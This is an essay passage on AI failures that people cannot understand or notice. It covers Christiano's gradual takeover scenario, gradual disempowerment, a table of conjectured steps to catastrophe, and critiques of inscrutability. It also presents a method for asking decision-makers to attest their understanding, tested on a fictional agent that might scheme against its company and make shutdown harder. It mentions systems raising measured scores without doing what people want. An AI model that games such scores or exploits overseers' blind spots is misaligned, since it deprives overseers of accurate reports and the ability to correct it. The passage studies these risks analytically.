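In the comments on his post, Christiano explained why people might not notice that things had gone badly wrong. He expected developers to prevent crude failures, such as machines that kill people, perhaps by training systems to act in ways that produce video footage people find acceptable. The footage would then look fine even when things had gone wrong, and to see the problem people would have to engage with complicated facts "beyond human comprehension". In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that the most likely dangerous scenarios involve a world in which very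 few people understand the most important domains. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he said that once people have made a collective system of machines much more powerful than themselves, they have no other options, the system could stop them, and eventually they can't roll the changes back.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without any coordinated attempt by machines to seize it. Firms and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Workers have received about 60% of national income in the United States for over a century. If machines did most of the work, companies and states would have less reason to look after people. Companies that kept strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that didn't. Firms and workers would also invest less in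 human skills once they expected automation, so people could lose expertise before the machines arrived. Markets might become too fast and complicated for people to understand or regulate. Each change would make the others harder to reverse, for instance if companies used their profits to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

In the gradual disempowerment account, incomprehension is only part of the problem. People might understand that they are losing influence and still fail to agree on how to stop it. Evidence for gradual disempowerment is therefore not necessarily evidence for incomprehensible failures.

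| Step towards catastrophe | Status |
|---|---|
| People approve machine work that they haven't checked or can't judge | Observed, for instance in software teams |
| Systems raise a measured score without doing what people want | Observed in experiments |
| Competition punishes organisations that check carefully | Conjectured, on economic grounds |
| Serious failures go unnoticed in many important systems at once | Conjectured |
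| People leave the repairs to machines and can't judge those either | Machine repairs observed, the rest mostly conjectured |
| Problems in the economy, culture and government reinforce each other | Conjectured |
| People can no longer reverse the changes | Conjectured |

The steps with the best evidence are the ones furthest from catastrophe. If each of the other five had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of the whole route would be about 3%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be about 33%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the calculation mainly shows how much the result depends on them.

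Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano's post, thought the middle stage of the scenario was unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to make better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they had lost the power to undo it, they would soon lose control almost completely. Christiano agreed that the middle stage might be short, perhaps on the order of a year, and said that in his median outcome people avoid catastrophe. But Shulman's hopeful case assumes that people can tell whether their AI is fairly well aligned, and under premise 4 they may be unable to.

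In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Richard Ngo argues that a system with a detailed understanding of the world wouldn't have a strong bias towards measurable goals. Developers could teach it to reason well on tasks with quick feedback, and it could then apply that skill to tasks with slow feedback. A machine could well learn to make good thirty-year plans this way. That would make failures less common, but people would still have trouble checking whether the skill had carried over.

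*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts also assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A visible disaster might well interrupt that progress, but failures that nobody notices would not, so they could do more harm in the long run than failures that look worse.

### Whether incomprehension only amplifies other risks

A critic could accept all of this and say, correctly, that incomprehension causes harm only by making other risks worse. That doesn't settle whether to address it directly, because one remedy can reduce many risks. Towns light their streets for this reason, even though darkness only makes other dangers worse, such as potholes and careless drivers.

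The critic's argument is still useful for deciding what to work on first. In the formula for uncaught errors, halving the error rate has the same effect as halving the share of errors that people miss. If a developer could halve the error rate in a week, but improving oversight would take years, the developer should start with the error rate.

### Human decisions are opaque too

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people often demand more transparency from machines than from humans. When a judge explains a sentence, people accept reasons such as the defendant's record and don't ask which neurons led to the decision. Zerilli and colleagues thought explanations at a similar level should usually be enough for a machine.

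People can be wrong about the reasons for their own decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none mentioned position when asked for their reasons. A hospital that rejects a program because nobody can explain its diagnoses may go back to doctors whose explanations are no more accurate than the shoppers' were.

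A fair test compares the machine with the people it would replace. People can check each other's decisions without reading minds. An appeal judge can review a sentence because she could have tried the case herself, but she could not review a machine's decision this way if the machine were better than every judge. A single model could also apply the same mistake to every case in the country, whereas a prejudiced judge may decide only a few hundred cases a year, and her colleagues probably have different prejudices. Both differences are good reasons to check machines more strictly, but not to demand a complete explanation of every decision.

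### Who benefits from calling a system inscrutable

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that critics make a category error when they call software impossible to understand. People built the system or chose it for a purpose, so they must have had reasons to think it adequate, and others can examine those reasons. Its inputs, outputs and outcomes can also be measured without understanding its mechanism. Kroll attributes inscrutability to the power that those who control a system have over those it affects. He calls it malpractice for a company to deploy a system without good evidence that it works, and he argues that calling the harm unforeseeable only excuses the company in advance.

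The Horizon case supports his view, because secrecy kept the postmasters baffled. The Post Office might have escaped some of the blame if it had been able to describe Horizon as a mysterious machine.

Kroll is right about responsibility, but people can be responsible for a system without being able to judge it. A minister who adopts a water plan she can't evaluate is responsible for the choice, but it will be decades before she can judge the plan by its outcomes. A similar difficulty arises in Kroll's example of a lending model that learns that well-dressed people tend to repay. He says reviewers should reject the model because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. But they first have to discover that it uses clothing, which may be hard if it works from photographs and no single parameter represents clothing.

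Kroll was also writing about systems built for a specific purpose, whereas people use today's general-purpose models for many tasks that the developers never tested them on. He could reply that whoever gives a model a new task must show that it is fit for that task. That seems right, and the requirement would apply even to a system that nobody understands.

### Obscurity is not evidence of danger

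In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) worry about extinction, but they accept that a model's opacity mainly reflects its complexity. Opacity doesn't prove that the model has a strategy of its own, and treating it as an existential threat is an interpretation, not an empirical finding.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are more critical of the whole field. In *AI going rogue?*, they reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They would rather study how AI is embedded in society now, including the power of large technology companies. They searched for papers in September 2024 and included only peer-reviewed work, so the review leaves out forum posts such as Christiano's and most of the recent evidence. Their criticism still applies to the conjectured steps in the table above, but much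 less to smaller failures, because researchers can already measure how often people miss a machine's errors.

Opacity by itself is no evidence that a system is dangerous. It does, however, weaken the evidence that would otherwise show that the system is safe. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious fault, and that good overseers would notice such a fault within a year 95% of the time. If a year passes without an alarm, and the overseers never raise false alarms, the chance of a fault falls to

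(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%

If the overseers would notice only 5% of the time, it falls to

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 9.5%

A year without reported failures is very reassuring if overseers are good at catching failures, but provides almost no reassurance if they are not. An institution that doesn't know how good its overseers are can't tell how much a clean record should reassure it.

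### Understanding as a condition of use

Incomprehensible failures have the same causes as other failures, but they show unusual signs and need some remedies of their own. Assessing any risk therefore includes considering whether the people in charge could recognize, diagnose and repair the failure. A company might, for example, publish its error rate together with the share of deliberately planted errors that its overseers catch.

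Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose asking decision-makers directly whether they understand the system. Before a company deploys an advanced system, it may write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. A good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett and colleagues think this may no longer be true, because companies are rushing and AI can write documents that look coherent without anybody understanding them.

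In their method, published in August, the decision-maker signs a statement that her understanding is sufficient. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why the decision was framed that way. She has to show that she can explain each of these, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. For example, a manager might have to predict what would happen if one of the safeguards failed. She also keeps a register of what she does not understand and says whether it matters. Someone could then challenge her on a particular gap before the launch, instead of discovering it after an accident.

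Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They considered the risk that the agent might scheme against the company. One challenge to the plan for shutting the agent down was that some of its code would already be in shipped products. The exercise led them to change the system and the safety argument as well as the documents. But they were testing their own method on a fictional company. Nobody has yet taken the tests they designed for decision-makers, and a manager might pass them by rehearsing good answers.

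The method could also favour systems that are easy to explain over systems that work. A register of gaps would not have caught the mistake doctors made with drugs for irregular heartbeats, because nobody knew there was a gap.

Refusing every system that nobody understands would also do harm. Suppose a program that reads scans would save 2,000 more lives a year than doctors do, but might have a hidden fault that kills 50,000 people before anyone notices. If the chance of this is 1% a year, the program causes 500 expected deaths a year and saves a net 1,500 lives. If the chance is 5%, it causes 2,500 expected deaths a year, more than the number of lives it saves. A hospital would have to decide whether to use the program without knowing which figure is closer, and waiting until researchers can explain it could lead to thousands of deaths.

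If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, a company that insists on understanding its systems may also lose its customers to one that doesn't, and the public would then be served by the less careful company. A requirement that applies to all competitors would reduce this problem, though firms in other countries might not have to follow it.

There are options between refusing a system and using it everywhere. A health service could try the scan program in a random half of its hospitals first, giving up half of the benefit for a while. A government can't apply a water plan to only half a country, but it can start with the measures it could reverse, such as new water prices, and leave the dam until last.
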